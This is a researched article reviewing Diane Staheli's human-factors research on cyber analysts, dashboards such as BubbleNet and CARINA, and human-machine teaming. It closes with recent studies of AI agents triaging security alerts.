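# Diane Staheli's research on human-centered AI and human-machine teaming at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

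## Who is Diane Staheli, and what problem did the research address?

Diane Staheli is a researcher in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Staheli spent about twelve years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and then led responsible AI at the US Defense Department, which uses the term for its policies and practices for making AI lawful, ethical, reliable and accountable. Staheli's papers from the Laboratory focus on cyber analysts, the people who watch computer networks for intruders, and the software they use. Analysts receive far more data than anyone could read. Staheli and various co-authors studied what would help them pick out the part that matters, and later which parts of the job software could take over.

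### Career

According to the author's note in *Cloudbreak* (2016), by Staheli, Mancuso and colleagues, Staheli studied communication, studio art and film as an undergraduate at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, then earned master's degrees in human factors at Bentley University and in information technology and software engineering at Harvard. Staheli worked in industry for ten years, at employers ranging from a home-networking startup to a global information security company, and joined Lincoln Laboratory in 2010. MIT runs the Laboratory, a federally funded research and development center in Lexington, Massachusetts, and government agencies, chiefly the Defense Department, pay for its work. In 2016 Staheli did field research there with security analysts and turned their needs into displays. Staheli's work later moved toward AI. USGIF's *Diane Staheli*, a biography last updated in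 March 2023, describes Staheli as the former leader of a Laboratory group on AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system performs as its users need it to.

Staheli next became chief of the responsible AI division at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence* put the appointment nearly nine months after the department's first AI ethics lead, Alka Patel, left in October 2021, so around June 2022. Staheli then moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Constellation Research's undated biography, *Diane Staheli*, gives the title there as Assistant Director, AI Applications, with responsibility for AI research for public missions and for AI risk management. It lists 24 years in technology, and a career that began around 2000 would reach 24 years in about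 2024, so the biography probably describes the months before the change of administration in January 2025. It does not show whether Staheli stayed on afterwards.

### The papers

Six papers on cyber analysts and their tools appeared between 2014 and 2019.

- **2014.** Staheli, Yu and colleagues, in *Visualization Evaluation for Cyber Security*, asked how researchers had been testing their security displays, and whether they had tested them with users at all. Staheli is the first of eight authors.
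- **2015.** McKenna, Staheli and Meyer, in *Unlocking User-Centered Design Methods for Building Cyber Security Visualizations*, asked which design methods work when analysts can spare very little time for designers. Staheli is the second of three.
- **2016.** The Cloudbreak article, with Staheli first of four, asked how a laboratory could get new security software to military commands faster than the ordinary purchasing cycle, which takes at least two to three years.
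- **2016.** McKenna, Staheli and colleagues (2016), in *BubbleNet*, asked whether one dashboard could help analysts find patterns in network traffic and also help them explain those patterns to managers. Staheli is the second of four.
- **2016.** Staheli, Mancuso and colleagues, in *Collaborative Data Analysis and Discovery for Cyber Security*, asked how analysts at different sites could share investigations before finishing them. Staheli is the first of eight.
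- **2019.** Gomez, Mancuso and Staheli (2019), in *Considerations for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity*, asked where software agents could work more closely with analysts. Staheli is the last of three.

The 2014 and 2015 papers appeared at VizSec, a research symposium on visualization for security that began in 2004. (In this literature, a visualization is an interactive display that encodes data as position, size, color or shape.) Staheli also helped organize the symposium. According to the Cloudbreak author's note, Staheli served on its program committee. RankDBLP, an index of computer science publications, lists Staheli second of five names at the head of the 2016 proceedings and first of eight for 2018. The index does not label the roles, but bibliographies usually list a volume's editors there.

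These papers are a partial record, because much of a defense laboratory's work is never published. The 2014 survey gives some of the reasons. Organizations tightly control who may enter the rooms where analysts work, and their policies often restrict or forbid sharing findings with outside researchers. The Cloudbreak team had been visiting military commands regularly since 2012, usually for a week or more at a time, but the resulting article is only fourteen pages long. None of the six papers focuses on AI assurance, although that was the field of the group Staheli led before moving to the Pentagon. The published record is therefore thinnest for the years most relevant to any connection between her work at the Laboratory and the responsible AI post.

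### What a cyber analyst does

CISA's *Cyber Defense Analyst*, a job description from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes an analyst who uses data from intrusion alerts, firewalls and traffic logs to analyze what is happening on the employer's network and reduce threats. Suppose a military command has a server for exchanging files with outsiders, and one night it starts receiving hundreds of failed logins an hour from a single foreign address. This example is invented, but the Cloudbreak team's software encountered a real attack of this type, called a "brute-force" attack, in which the intruder guesses passwords by trial and error.

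Each attempt leaves a network record, a line of data about one communication between two computers. The record includes the time, the two addresses and perhaps a category or priority. An intrusion-detection system, a program that compares traffic with a set of rules, matches the burst of failures to one of them and raises an alert.

The analyst can't tell from the alert alone whether an attacker is guessing passwords or a contractor's machine is retrying an old password every few seconds because nobody updated it. Finding the context to decide is slow. McKenna and colleagues reproduce an earlier study's description of how one analyst investigated a suspect address. That analyst opened several tools in different windows to find the machine's name, its place in the network or the building, its operating system and update status, its owner, and the owner's phone number. For the file server,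 the analyst would also want to know who controls the foreign address, whether it has contacted other machines and, above all, whether any of the logins succeeded.

That is the work for one alert, and monitoring policies at the military cyber centers in the Cloudbreak project produced millions a day, far more than their teams could look at. The problem has outlasted the research program. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) still describes an overwhelming volume of alerts, a shortage of skilled analysts and tools that do not work together.

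Once the analyst has the context, they have to judge whether the activity matters. In the paper on collaboration, Staheli and colleagues write that analysts compare what they see with a mental picture of what is normal for that network, built mostly from earlier observations. If the failed logins come from the contractor, the analyst closes the ticket and moves on. If one login succeeded at three in the morning and a large file left the server ten minutes later, the analyst writes a report.

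The same team interviewed 37 people at eight work centers of one global organization and found that reports move up a fairly regular chain. The analyst decides whether to report at all, a supervisor decides whether the report is complete and accurate enough to pass on, and a manager chooses what to brief to the leadership. At the top, a director weighs the risk to the whole organization and sets priorities, which are passed back down. The information loses detail at every step up. One analyst told the BubbleNet team that with management "you have 60 seconds to make your case".

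### From raw data to incident

The example also shows how software and analysts reduce a mass of data to something a director can act on. The raw data include every network record and the server's own logs. Software filters these by rule and produces alerts. Analysts then discard the false alarms by hand and select the events that deserve attention, such as the successful login at three in the morning. When an analyst connects several events, here the guessing, the login and the outgoing file, they become an incident.

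McKenna and colleagues drew a version of this path in 2015, extending a model by Anita D'Amico and Kirsten Whitley. For *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (2005), D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues had interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organizations, in the Defense Department and in industry. The 2015 version includes anomalies (unusual patterns) as well as alerts, and it shows the results feeding back into the raw data. After the file-server incident, for instance, the team might write a new rule that flags any successful login after fifty failures. In practice, the terms are used more loosely than in the diagram. The Cloudbreak article refers to "tens of millions of cyber events daily", using "event" for data near the raw end of the path, before any analyst has looked at it.

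Every step in this path discards data, which is one reason an analyst can never prove a network safe. If the intruder had bought a working password instead of guessing one, there would be no failed logins and no alert, only one ordinary-looking login among thousands. The logs might still contain the evidence, but nobody would have a reason to look for it. Some machines have no sensors, administrators delete old logs to save space, and intruders try to erase traces of their activity. Finding an intruder proves that someone broke in, but an analyst who finds nothing has learned only that nothing in the available data matched the search.

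The network also keeps changing, so what was normal last month may not be normal today. Gomez and colleagues call such an environment "uniquely challenging" to understand because the activity is so dynamic and may come from an adversary. They add that mistakes in reasoning can let attacks go unnoticed or make their effects worse.

### Situational awareness, design, teaming and trust

**Cyber situational awareness** is knowing what is happening on a network, what it means and what may happen next. Human-factors researchers usually divide it into three levels, following a model Mica Endsley published in 1995. In the file-server case, perceiving is seeing the failed logins. Understanding is realizing that someone has been guessing passwords and that one guess worked. Projecting is expecting the intruder to use the stolen account to reach other machines, and acting before that happens. A screen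 full of alerts helps an analyst perceive events but may not help them understand those events or project what comes next.

Gutzwiller, Hunt and Lange (2016), in *A task analysis toward characterizing cyber-cognitive situation awareness (CCSA) in cyber defense*, treat the human defender's awareness as paramount to the quality of decisions. That awareness requires more than network data. The Cloudbreak article lists six classes of information that a military command needs: current threats, anomalous activity, vulnerabilities, the systems its missions depend on, its readiness, and the operations under way. The analyst at the file server needs to know about current operations as much as they need the logs, since a break-in matters more if a relief operation is using that server this week. Staheli and colleagues use a relief operation as their own example. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami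 in Japan, US Pacific Command had to coordinate 24,000 service members with software that different organizations had acquired for their own needs and that could not easily exchange data. Commanders received either too little information or too much, which the article calls "drought or deluge".

**User-centered design** means building a tool by studying its users first and then testing it with them repeatedly. Under the international standard that the team followed, designers should also understand the users' tasks and surroundings, consider the whole experience of using the tool, and include several disciplines in the design team. The Cloudbreak article describes a small case much like the file-server example. While watching an operator prepare an incident report, the developers saw the operator highlight tens of table rows with the mouse and paste them into a spreadsheet. Nobody had asked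 for an export function, but the developers wrote one, tested it and delivered it to several commands within three days. They found that formal evaluations gave them overall impressions of the software, while the most useful feedback came from watching people work. Research on users normally delays the first working version, which Cloudbreak tried to avoid by releasing small pieces of software quickly and correcting them as users responded.

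**Human-machine teaming** means dividing a task between people and software that each contribute judgments and adjust to the other. A program that ranks the file-server alert above the night's other alerts, shows the machine's owner and update status, and explains the ranking would fit this definition better than an intrusion-detection system that sends an alert whenever a rule matches. If the analyst replied that the foreign address belongs to a contractor, the program would then rank similar alerts lower. The analyst would still judge whether the activity matters, but would spend less of the evening opening windows.

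**Appropriate trust** means relying on a tool as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Suppose the ranking program has a good record on password guessing, which produces a burst of traffic, and a poor one on stolen passwords, which produce almost none. An analyst with appropriate trust relies on the ranking for guessing attacks and checks by hand for stolen passwords. If the analyst always trusted the ranking, alerts about stolen passwords would go unread at the bottom of the list. The program would also serve no purpose if the analyst redid its work on every alert.

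McKenna and colleagues note in the BubbleNet paper, citing earlier research, that analysts have been hesitant to trust visualizations in their own work. The 2014 survey suggests that trust is better founded when users understand both the data and the display. It reports, as an untested observation, that the most effective users knew where the data came from and how the display had transformed them, and so could allow for the limits of both.

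## How did the team design and test displays for analysts?

### The 2014 survey

By 2014, researchers at the VizSec symposium had spent ten years building displays for cyber analysts, mostly without checking whether the displays helped. Staheli and colleagues reviewed 130 papers from the symposium and found some form of evaluation in 49. They recorded what each evaluation measured, which technique it used and who took part.

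Researchers most often evaluated whether a display's features were useful (27 papers). They also evaluated how easy the display was to use or learn (16) and how well people performed a set task with it (14). Only three papers measured cognitive workload, or how hard the user has to think, and two examined the effect on collaboration. The low number for workload is surprising because information overload was a standing concern in the field. Other measures can also miss changes in workload. Staheli and colleagues cite brain-sensing research that detected these changes when people's accuracy and stated preferences hardly moved.

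None of the papers followed analysts from their first training on a tool until they were proficient. Many had a section headed "case study", but in most of these the author demonstrated how somebody might use the tool. A formal case study needs real users and real data. Of 44 papers since 2006 with either a demonstration or a formal case study, six had a formal one. Demonstrating that a display can represent an attack doesn't show that an analyst who doesn't already know about the attack would notice it.

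The figures on who took part are less reliable. Staheli and colleagues write in the text that 46% of evaluations involved no users and 32% involved experts, but these shares do not match their own table:

| Who took part | Count in the table | Share of the table's total | Share given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No users | 45 | 49% | 46% |
| Expert users | 21 | 23% | 32% |
| Non-expert users | 17 | 18% | 10% |
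| Not reported | 9 | 10% | 12% |

The counts also add up to 92, although only 49 papers had an evaluation, and the paper gives no reason for the difference. In both sets of figures, almost half the evaluations involved no users. It is unclear whether experts took part in a third of them or in less than a quarter.

Sethi, Paci and Wills later introduced a second error in *EEVi*, a framework for judging security displays, by citing the 46% as a share of all 130 papers. That makes the field look better than it was, because 81 of the 130 papers (62%) had no evaluation, with or without users.

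Staheli and colleagues distinguish two reasons for evaluating a tool. **Formative evaluation** is meant to improve the design while designers are still deciding what to build or change. **Summative evaluation** measures how good a fairly mature tool is, for instance so that an organization can decide whether to pay for its development. The two overlap, since designers usually fix the problems they find in a summative test.

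Both kinds of study need analysts, who are hard to reach. Besides the locked rooms and restrictive policies, the survey team describe managers who find it difficult to justify taking analysts away from their daily work, because there is little evidence that the studies are worth the time. That evidence would have to come from the studies that managers are reluctant to allow. One possible solution was the "living laboratory", in which researchers and analysts share a workplace. Some universities and national laboratories had begun to try it.

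### Did practice improve?

Later reviews show little sign of a large improvement. *Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (Jiang, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2022) examined 54 papers. In 28 of them, the best evidence for the display was a demonstration or a toy example, and five offered no evidence. Organizations used four of the displays in everyday practice. Only nine papers described consulting real users or industrial partners about what the display should do.

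This sample differed from the 2014 one and included some older work, so the two reviews cannot establish a trend. One of the four displays in everyday use did receive the kind of long-term study that Staheli and colleagues had found missing. Its researchers watched analysts use it at a large security operations center over six months and collected their comments by email over twelve months.

Reviewers of neighboring fields have similar complaints. According to *A Survey on Immersive Cyber Situational Awareness Systems* (2024), which covers virtual and augmented reality displays, most of the user studies had few participants. According to *State-of-the-Art in Software Security Visualization* (2025), researchers still don't agree on standard measures, which makes it hard to compare results between tools. *Riverside* (2022), a design study of a network display, cites the 2015 paper by McKenna,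 Staheli and Meyer for its claim that designers often ignore user input or never ask for it, so the claim is not new evidence.

### Three methods for working with few analysts

In that 2015 paper, McKenna and colleagues reviewed the most recent five years of VizSec papers. About 40% of the 51 papers included evaluation with users. Only seven described repeated testing to improve a design, and one team had gathered users' needs and ideas before building anything. Designs are easiest to change early, so the paper focuses on methods that work at that stage and take little of an analyst's time. The team tried these methods while redesigning a security firm's large software tool and while designing a new dashboard, which became BubbleNet.

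**Qualitative coding** means tagging passages of text by topic and looking for patterns among the tags. The team had limited access to the tool's users for the redesign, so four designers coded three published studies in which other researchers had interviewed and observed analysts. They pulled out quotations and models, tagged them under headings such as roles, tasks and workflows, and met repeatedly until they agreed on the tags. The work took under two months.

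The coding pointed the team to four areas for improvement: usability, workflow, how appealing the tool was, and how it showed time. The redesigned version had a new overview timeline, a way for analysts to share messages, and a clearer distinction between vulnerabilities and alerts. Defense Department analysts compared it with the old version and found it more usable and effective. McKenna and colleagues do not report how many analysts took part or how large the difference was, so the result is hard to weigh. They also warn that published studies may miss details of a particular workplace and that coding should not replace access to real users. Sethi and colleagues later adopted the method for their own framework because they too could not get enough access to experts.

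The team developed personas during the dashboard project, when it did not yet know who the users would be. Over six weeks, the team held a dozen interviews with analysts, managers, researchers who worked in cyber operations and people on the business side. It used these interviews and the existing literature to write four personas: a cyber analyst, the manager of a network operations center, a director of information technology and a chief executive. Each persona describes the person's goal, their knowledge of cyber security and operations, the time span they care about and the questions they ask. The analyst wants to know what happened on the network last night and what looks different, while the chief executive wants to know how to keep the organization running and which critical systems are most at risk.

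The whole exercise took under three months and mainly helped the team decide whom to leave out. After comparing the four profiles, they chose to design for analysts and managers, not directors and chief executives, and judged later decisions against those two profiles. However, a persona's quality depends on the interviews behind it, and a dozen interviews across four kinds of user is only about three each. The *Riverside* team interviewed 24 network and security professionals themselves instead, because they did not want to rely on generic models that could not cover every use.

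**Data sketches** are quick trial displays made with existing software, so that users can react to them before anyone writes a new tool. An analyst at the University of Utah supplied a five-minute record of the university's network traffic, with more than 2.3 million flows (summaries of communication between computers). The team spent a month drawing the data in different ways, added some images from published papers, and showed twenty sketches to the same analyst in a three-hour session. The method took about two months in all.

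The analyst doubted that network graphs, which draw each address as a dot and each connection as a line, could show anything meaningful at that scale. Treemaps, which divide a rectangle into tiles sized by quantity, confused the analyst at first and seemed less useful even after an explanation. The analyst liked the maps and also a three-dimensional chart, despite the team's repeated warnings that such charts are hard to use.

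These opinions warrant caution, partly because they come from one person, as McKenna and colleagues acknowledge. They report that this analyst liked some of the maps for their novelty, and they advise designers to show sketches again later because users may praise something merely for being new. The analyst also called the time of an event one of the least important pieces of data, but when other analysts tried the dashboard, its display of time was among the parts they liked and used most.

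### BubbleNet

The team worked on BubbleNet with about two dozen security experts over two years. After choosing their two personas, McKenna and colleagues sketched two dozen ways of drawing the data and scored each against a list of user needs.

The team built the first prototype around a treemap of network records, grouped by country and city. Checking it against standard usability guidelines led to only small corrections. After the data sketches, the team made a larger change, replacing the treemap in the second prototype with a map on which each country is a circle. Unlike a map, a treemap needed explaining, which was a serious drawback in a tool meant to help in short briefings. Treemap tiles also become long and thin if they keep roughly their geographical positions, which makes their sizes hard to compare, but keeping them nearly square moves neighboring countries apart. The team dropped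 cities because their locations were less certain and mattered less to users.

In the final version, the size of a circle represents the number of records from that country, and its color shows whether that number is above average (red) or below (blue). Beside the map are four other views:

- a bar chart of records per day, with a heatmap below it that has a column for each day of one week and a row for each hour, shaded by the number of records
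- bar charts that divide the records by priority and category
- a table of the types of record in the current selection
- a panel that describes the selection and how far it departs from the average

The views are linked, so selecting something in one filters the others. Suppose an analyst opens BubbleNet the morning after the password-guessing attack on the file server. It starts with the latest day and the whole world, and one country's circle is large and red. When the analyst hovers over the circle, the heatmap shows only that country's records, with a few dark squares in the early hours of the morning. The analyst clicks the circle to keep the country selected, then hovers over one dark square, and the bar charts and table show the kinds of alert that arrived in that hour. The contractor's machine would have produced an even shade all day and night, so the burst is a reason to look further.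 The analyst would do that in other software, since the table gives details but does not filter the other views.

BubbleNet sizes its circles on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in records adds the same amount to a circle's size. This keeps a country with one record visible next to a country with hundreds of thousands, but it makes sizes hard to compare by eye, so the display also shows the exact numbers as text. The team tested BubbleNet on a month of alerts from an intrusion-detection system, about a million records. The bigger limitation is that an intruder who logged in with a bought password and raised no alert would not appear on the screen.

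### The usability test

Five analysts and four managers tried the second prototype with live data from an organization's network. Each had a one-hour session with a moderator and a note-taker, who had both co-written the paper. After a scripted tour, the participants carried out set tasks while thinking aloud, said how they might use the dashboard, and filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. BubbleNet's mean score was 74.7, compared with 68 for the average system.

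McKenna and colleagues describe this as above average. They give no margin of error, but the nine scores they publish (80, 80, 90, 77.5, 72.5, 42.5, 80, 85 and 65) have a standard deviation of about 14 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of roughly 64 to 85. That range includes the norm of 68, so the scores are compatible with a dashboard of average usability.

Much of the uncertainty comes from one analyst's score of 42.5. Without it, the mean would be 78.75 and the interval, about 72 to 85, would lie above the norm. Because this analyst completed the tasks and raised the same concerns as the others, the team suggests that the person rates things strictly. That may be true, but it is a guess made after seeing the score, and it is not a good enough reason to exclude one of nine participants.

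The participants also did not all see the same version of the prototype. The first few had trouble with bars that contained two separate places to click, and the team fixed this before the remaining sessions. This was sensible for a formative test because it kept later participants from spending their hour on a known fault. McKenna and colleagues expect that repeating the whole test would only have raised the score. The final dashboard differs further from the one participants rated, because the red and blue coloring, the table of records, clearer feedback on selections and the keyboard controls all resulted from the sessions.

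The team did not compare BubbleNet with another tool, so the test cannot show whether it was better than the software the analysts already used. They also did not measure whether people found attacks more accurately or quickly. This would have been difficult with live traffic, because nobody has a full list of the attacks in it. Staheli and colleagues had described the same dilemma in 2014, writing that real data make a study realistic, while prepared data with known attacks let researchers score and repeat it.

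Other teams have measured accuracy. *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations* (Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2010) found that analysts were more accurate with a visual display and recommendations. Staheli and colleagues singled out that study as an exception to the usual practice. In the *Riverside* test, ten security professionals looked for malicious activity in a staged incident. Two found every part of the attack and four missed only one. That test also had few participants, but it directly measured whether people could find an attack with the display.

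### The case for the design, and its use in practice

McKenna and colleagues' case for BubbleNet depends more on what participants said and did than on the score. One analyst found a pattern in a particular country and said that reading the alerts as text would never have revealed it. Another could have written a search query to get the same information but found the dashboard easier. Participants used the bar charts and heatmap most, and they liked being able to filter everything with one click or none. Managers rated the dashboard as less complex and easier to learn than analysts did, which is encouraging for a tool meant for briefings, although the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. The participants' comments are good evidence that the display can reveal patterns that are hard to see in text, but the paper doesn't examine whether any of those patterns mattered for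 security.

On the questionnaire, participants gave lower ratings to the statement that they would like to use the system frequently. McKenna and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the dashboard was easy to use but not useful enough.

The team installed the finished BubbleNet in a research network operations center, where it ran on live data from a single source over a short range of dates. They then demonstrated it to analysts and managers at three cyber operations centers, using several relevant datasets. People there liked the simple map and the way the views worked together. They mainly criticized the design for not extending well to many data sources at once, because operational analysts need that capability.

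To show every source, the team had to give up the tight links between BubbleNet's views, which could filter one another because they all drew on the same records with the same fields. In the operational tool, a map fills the background and a list at the side shows the available data. The user chooses how to display each source, arranges the displays on the screen, and can save and share the layout. The team brought back treemaps and network graphs as options, though they had done badly in the data sketches. The team still had to work out how to connect the separate displays and keep their colors and symbols consistent.

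Users of the operational tool expressed interest in using it for daily work. When the paper appeared in 2016, the team planned to run a formal summative evaluation but had not yet done so.

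## How should analysts and machines share the work, and how far should analysts trust the machine?

A display such as BubbleNet helps one person explore data, but an investigation at a large organization often involves analysts at several sites. In June 2016, Staheli and colleagues presented a design for CARINA (Cyber Analyst Real-Time Integrated Notebook Application), a digital notebook, connected directly to an organization's security data, in which those analysts could work together. The team hoped CARINA would eventually learn from its users what they needed next, which would make it more like a teammate.

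### The field study behind CARINA

The requirements came from the 37 interviews, which the team held at eight work centers over three months. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered fourteen prepared questions on topics such as daily tasks, contacts and decisions. Staheli and colleagues turned the answers into four personas (analyst, supervisor, manager and director) and drew graphs of who exchanged information with whom across 26 organizations.

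Analysts collaborated the most. They asked analysts at other sites what they were seeing, while supervisors dealt mainly with their own staff and directors had little time to talk to anyone. Few people above the analysts exchanged information with their counterparts at other sites. Even the analysts complained that they did not know what their colleagues were working on, and supervisors had trouble handing over investigations between shifts.

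People at every level described their decisions as either very simple or very complex, with almost nothing in between. Closing a ticket is a simple decision. It concerns one event in one organization and follows a standard procedure, so the analyst often makes the final decision and superiors may never hear of it. A complex decision covers several events and sites and needs people from across the organization. The team found no way for simple decisions to build up into complex ones, and thought this might be the most troubling result. If an intruder guesses passwords at four sites, four analysts may each close a ticket about failed logins without anyone noticing that the attacks are connected.

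Sharing unfinished work would help, but an expert's reputation depends on being the one who finds the important detail buried in the data, and an analyst who posts a promising lead may see someone else finish it. The paper does not report how many of the 37 interviewees supported each finding, and all of them worked for one organization.

### One investigation in CARINA

Suppose the analyst responsible for the file server has CARINA. The analyst searches several data sources for the foreign address and saves the search to be notified of new matches. One result is the successful login at three in the morning. The analyst saves it as a "snippet", a selected piece of data, in a new investigation, and adds the large outgoing file as a second snippet. The analyst links the two and adds a note that the contractor says nobody was working that night. CARINA may suggest similar cases or other useful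 data.

The analyst can keep the investigation private until it is finished or let others find it. If the investigation is open, analysts at other sites see it in a list of current investigations, with a small picture of its data and the organizations taking part. One of them recognizes the address and adds snippets from another network. CARINA then helps turn the material into a brief for the director that omits most of the detail and explains why the incident matters.

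Sharing this early would let other sites respond before anyone had written a final report. It could also spread mistakes sooner, because colleagues who read an early note that was wrong would base their own work on it.

### Rewarding analysts and learning from them

To encourage sharing, the team designed a leaderboard that ranks people and organizations on measures such as contributions to investigations and cases shared. These counts reward the behavior the team wanted, but they measure activity. An analyst could climb the ranking by opening a case for every burst of failed logins, while a colleague who spent a week proving that one quiet login was hostile would gain little credit. The extra cases would also give everyone else more to read. Staheli and colleagues do not describe a measure of quality. One option would be to count how often other analysts used a snippet in an incident they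 later confirmed.

The team also wanted to train a model on a log of analysts' searches, snippets and notes. The model would estimate how an analyst's current task relates to the available data, then recommend search results, highlight relevant records or prepare events the analyst is likely to need. If analysts who find a successful login after many failures usually look for outgoing files next, CARINA could have those records ready. This would make it a machine teammate rather than just a shared tool, because it would adjust to analysts' judgments as well as store them. However, a model that learns from where analysts look may miss intruders elsewhere. If nobody investigates ordinary-looking logins, the model has no examples to teach it to suggest them.

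The paper describes a prototype but reports no test of its results. The researchers planned to deploy CARINA in a working operations center, but first had to decide how to evaluate team decisions. They do not appear to have published an account of a deployment or evaluation since.

### The 2019 proposal for machine teammates

Two of CARINA's designers, Mancuso and Staheli, wrote about machine teammates again three years later in the paper with Gomez. Earlier researchers had studied human-machine teaming with unmanned vehicles, where a supervisor can watch the machine and redirect it. An analyst cannot easily check a software agent by watching it, because the agent works through data the analyst has not read. Gomez and colleagues therefore expect teaming in cyber defense to depend as much on analysts and agents exchanging complex findings as on assigning tasks.

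They divide the work into three stages. Most of the machine's duties below are proposals.

| Stage | What the machine does | What the person does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizing data | Watches data feeds for unusual changes, tests sensors and suggests where to add them | Decides what to monitor, what the data mean and who may see them | A gap in the sensors makes an attacked machine look safe |
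| Building and using analytic tools | Turns data into displays, looks for patterns and records how it reached each result | Builds the tools, interprets and checks the results, and corrects them | A bug or a badly designed chart misleads the analyst, who has no cheap way to check it |
| Human assessment | Links findings to their sources and helps supervisors balance workloads | Explains what happened and decides what to report | An analyst reports too much and overloads superiors, or too little and leaves them uninformed |

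Preparing data can take 80% or more of an analyst's time, according to research that Gomez and colleagues cite, so the first stage has a lot of work that machines could take over. For example, a machine could regularly generate harmless traffic that the sensors ought to detect, then check that the records arrive. At the file server, this could expose a broken sensor before an intruder benefited from it. For the second stage, Gomez and colleagues propose a "living notebook" that combines analysts' notes with the software's findings and changes as new data arrive, which is close to the idea of CARINA. For the third, they suggest measuring analysts' fatigue and stress to help supervisors assign work, though analysts might well object.

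The paper ends with a research roadmap that sorts goals by whether the team thought researchers could reach them within two to five, five to ten, or ten to twenty years of 2019. For all three periods, the team hoped for tools that would track where findings came from, connect related information and help people communicate. They urged researchers to start from analysts' problems instead of simply building new technology. The roadmap is a set of informed judgments, and Gomez and colleagues say that it does not come from a rigorous analysis.

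### What the papers say about trust

An analyst who cannot watch the machine needs another basis for trusting it. The papers' main suggestion is provenance, a record of where data came from and what happened to it. In the Cloudbreak project, Staheli and colleagues found that one map might combine hundreds of sources, making it hard to track where each item came from. Users also needed to know how recent the data was. Gomez and colleagues would extend the record to the machine's analysis, including how uncertain its conclusions are. They also want explanations of machine learning to serve the analysts who depend on it as well as the developers who build it.

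CARINA's logs offered an indirect way to observe trust. Analysts who avoid a data source may distrust it, but Staheli and colleagues recognize that they may also find it less useful than another source, so someone would still have to ask them why they avoid it.

None of the six papers measured trust experimentally, so the team's suggestions remain plausible but untested. An experiment could give analysts a tool with known errors and record whether they rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong. Later evidence on explanations is mixed. The research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) indicates that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but that they reduce this overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes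 an earlier case in which analysts made little use of an explainable AI tool and became no more accurate with it.

### Why a flag and a silence deserve different trust

How far analysts should trust a detector also depends on how rare attacks are. In this invented example, 10 of 10,000 records are malicious. The detector catches 9 of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless records.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
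|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 | 9,891 |

Only about 8% of the flagged records are malicious, because harmless records outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1. Only one of the 9,891 unflagged records is malicious. The analyst should treat a flag as a reason to look further, and can usually leave any single unflagged record alone.

The network is still at risk, because one of the records nobody will read is malicious. Even without a detector, a record chosen at random would be harmless 99.9% of the time, so the detector is only partly responsible for how rarely an unflagged record is malicious. Its misses may also be concentrated in one kind of attack, such as those using stolen passwords, in which case the lack of an alert is weaker evidence that no such attack has occurred.

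### What AI agents now do

In the 2016 and 2019 papers, analysts still ran the investigation. Language models now do much of the searching and writing. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centers and identified 15 uses for the models. In an earlier field study, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), they mostly wanted help making sense of data, such as an explanation of a command.

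AI agents can now investigate a routine ticket from start to finish. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university's security operations center, where two researchers worked as analysts and built an agent. The agent searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can only read data, and an analyst closes every ticket.

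Six analysts used the agent on 108 tickets. They kept at least some of its text on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. The agent did most of the gathering and writing, while analysts kept the final judgment. The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, although that figure relies on their own estimates of how long tickets took by hand.

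Analysts still rarely used the agent until they could check its sources. At first, the agent reported its lookups as text, and analysts tried it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted. Because the model could not make up a screenshot as it could text, analysts could check the evidence at a glance. In the last four weeks of the study, they used the agent on almost half of the center's tickets. The researchers made other changes too and had no control group, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

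The agent also lacked local knowledge. It called 40 tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. CARINA's designers had hoped that software would learn such things from logs. Albanese and colleagues have a similar plan for AI "apprentices", but their prototype did not yet learn from analysts' corrections. On ten real tickets, the prototype found relevant information for eight and produced invented or irrelevant evidence for the other two.

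Analysts in the university study solved this more simply, by writing their own standing instructions for the agent. With these, the median similarity between the agent's draft and the filed report was 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Banstola and colleagues did not assign the instructions at random, so the difference may partly reflect which analysts wrote their own and which tickets they used them for.

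### When the machine finds nothing

Letting a machine dismiss alerts is riskier than letting it gather evidence, because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. This is a new form of the 2019 concern about gaps in the data, because an agent that searches for the wrong address or hour will also find nothing.

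The published scores imply that 134 of the best approach's 135 flags were right, while 91 of its 1,112 dismissals were missed attacks. In the invented example, dismissals were far more reliable than flags. Here flags were more reliable because the agent raised almost no false alarms but missed many more attacks, and because attacks were much more common in the test. An analyst therefore needs to know both a tool's error rates and how common attacks are on the network being monitored.

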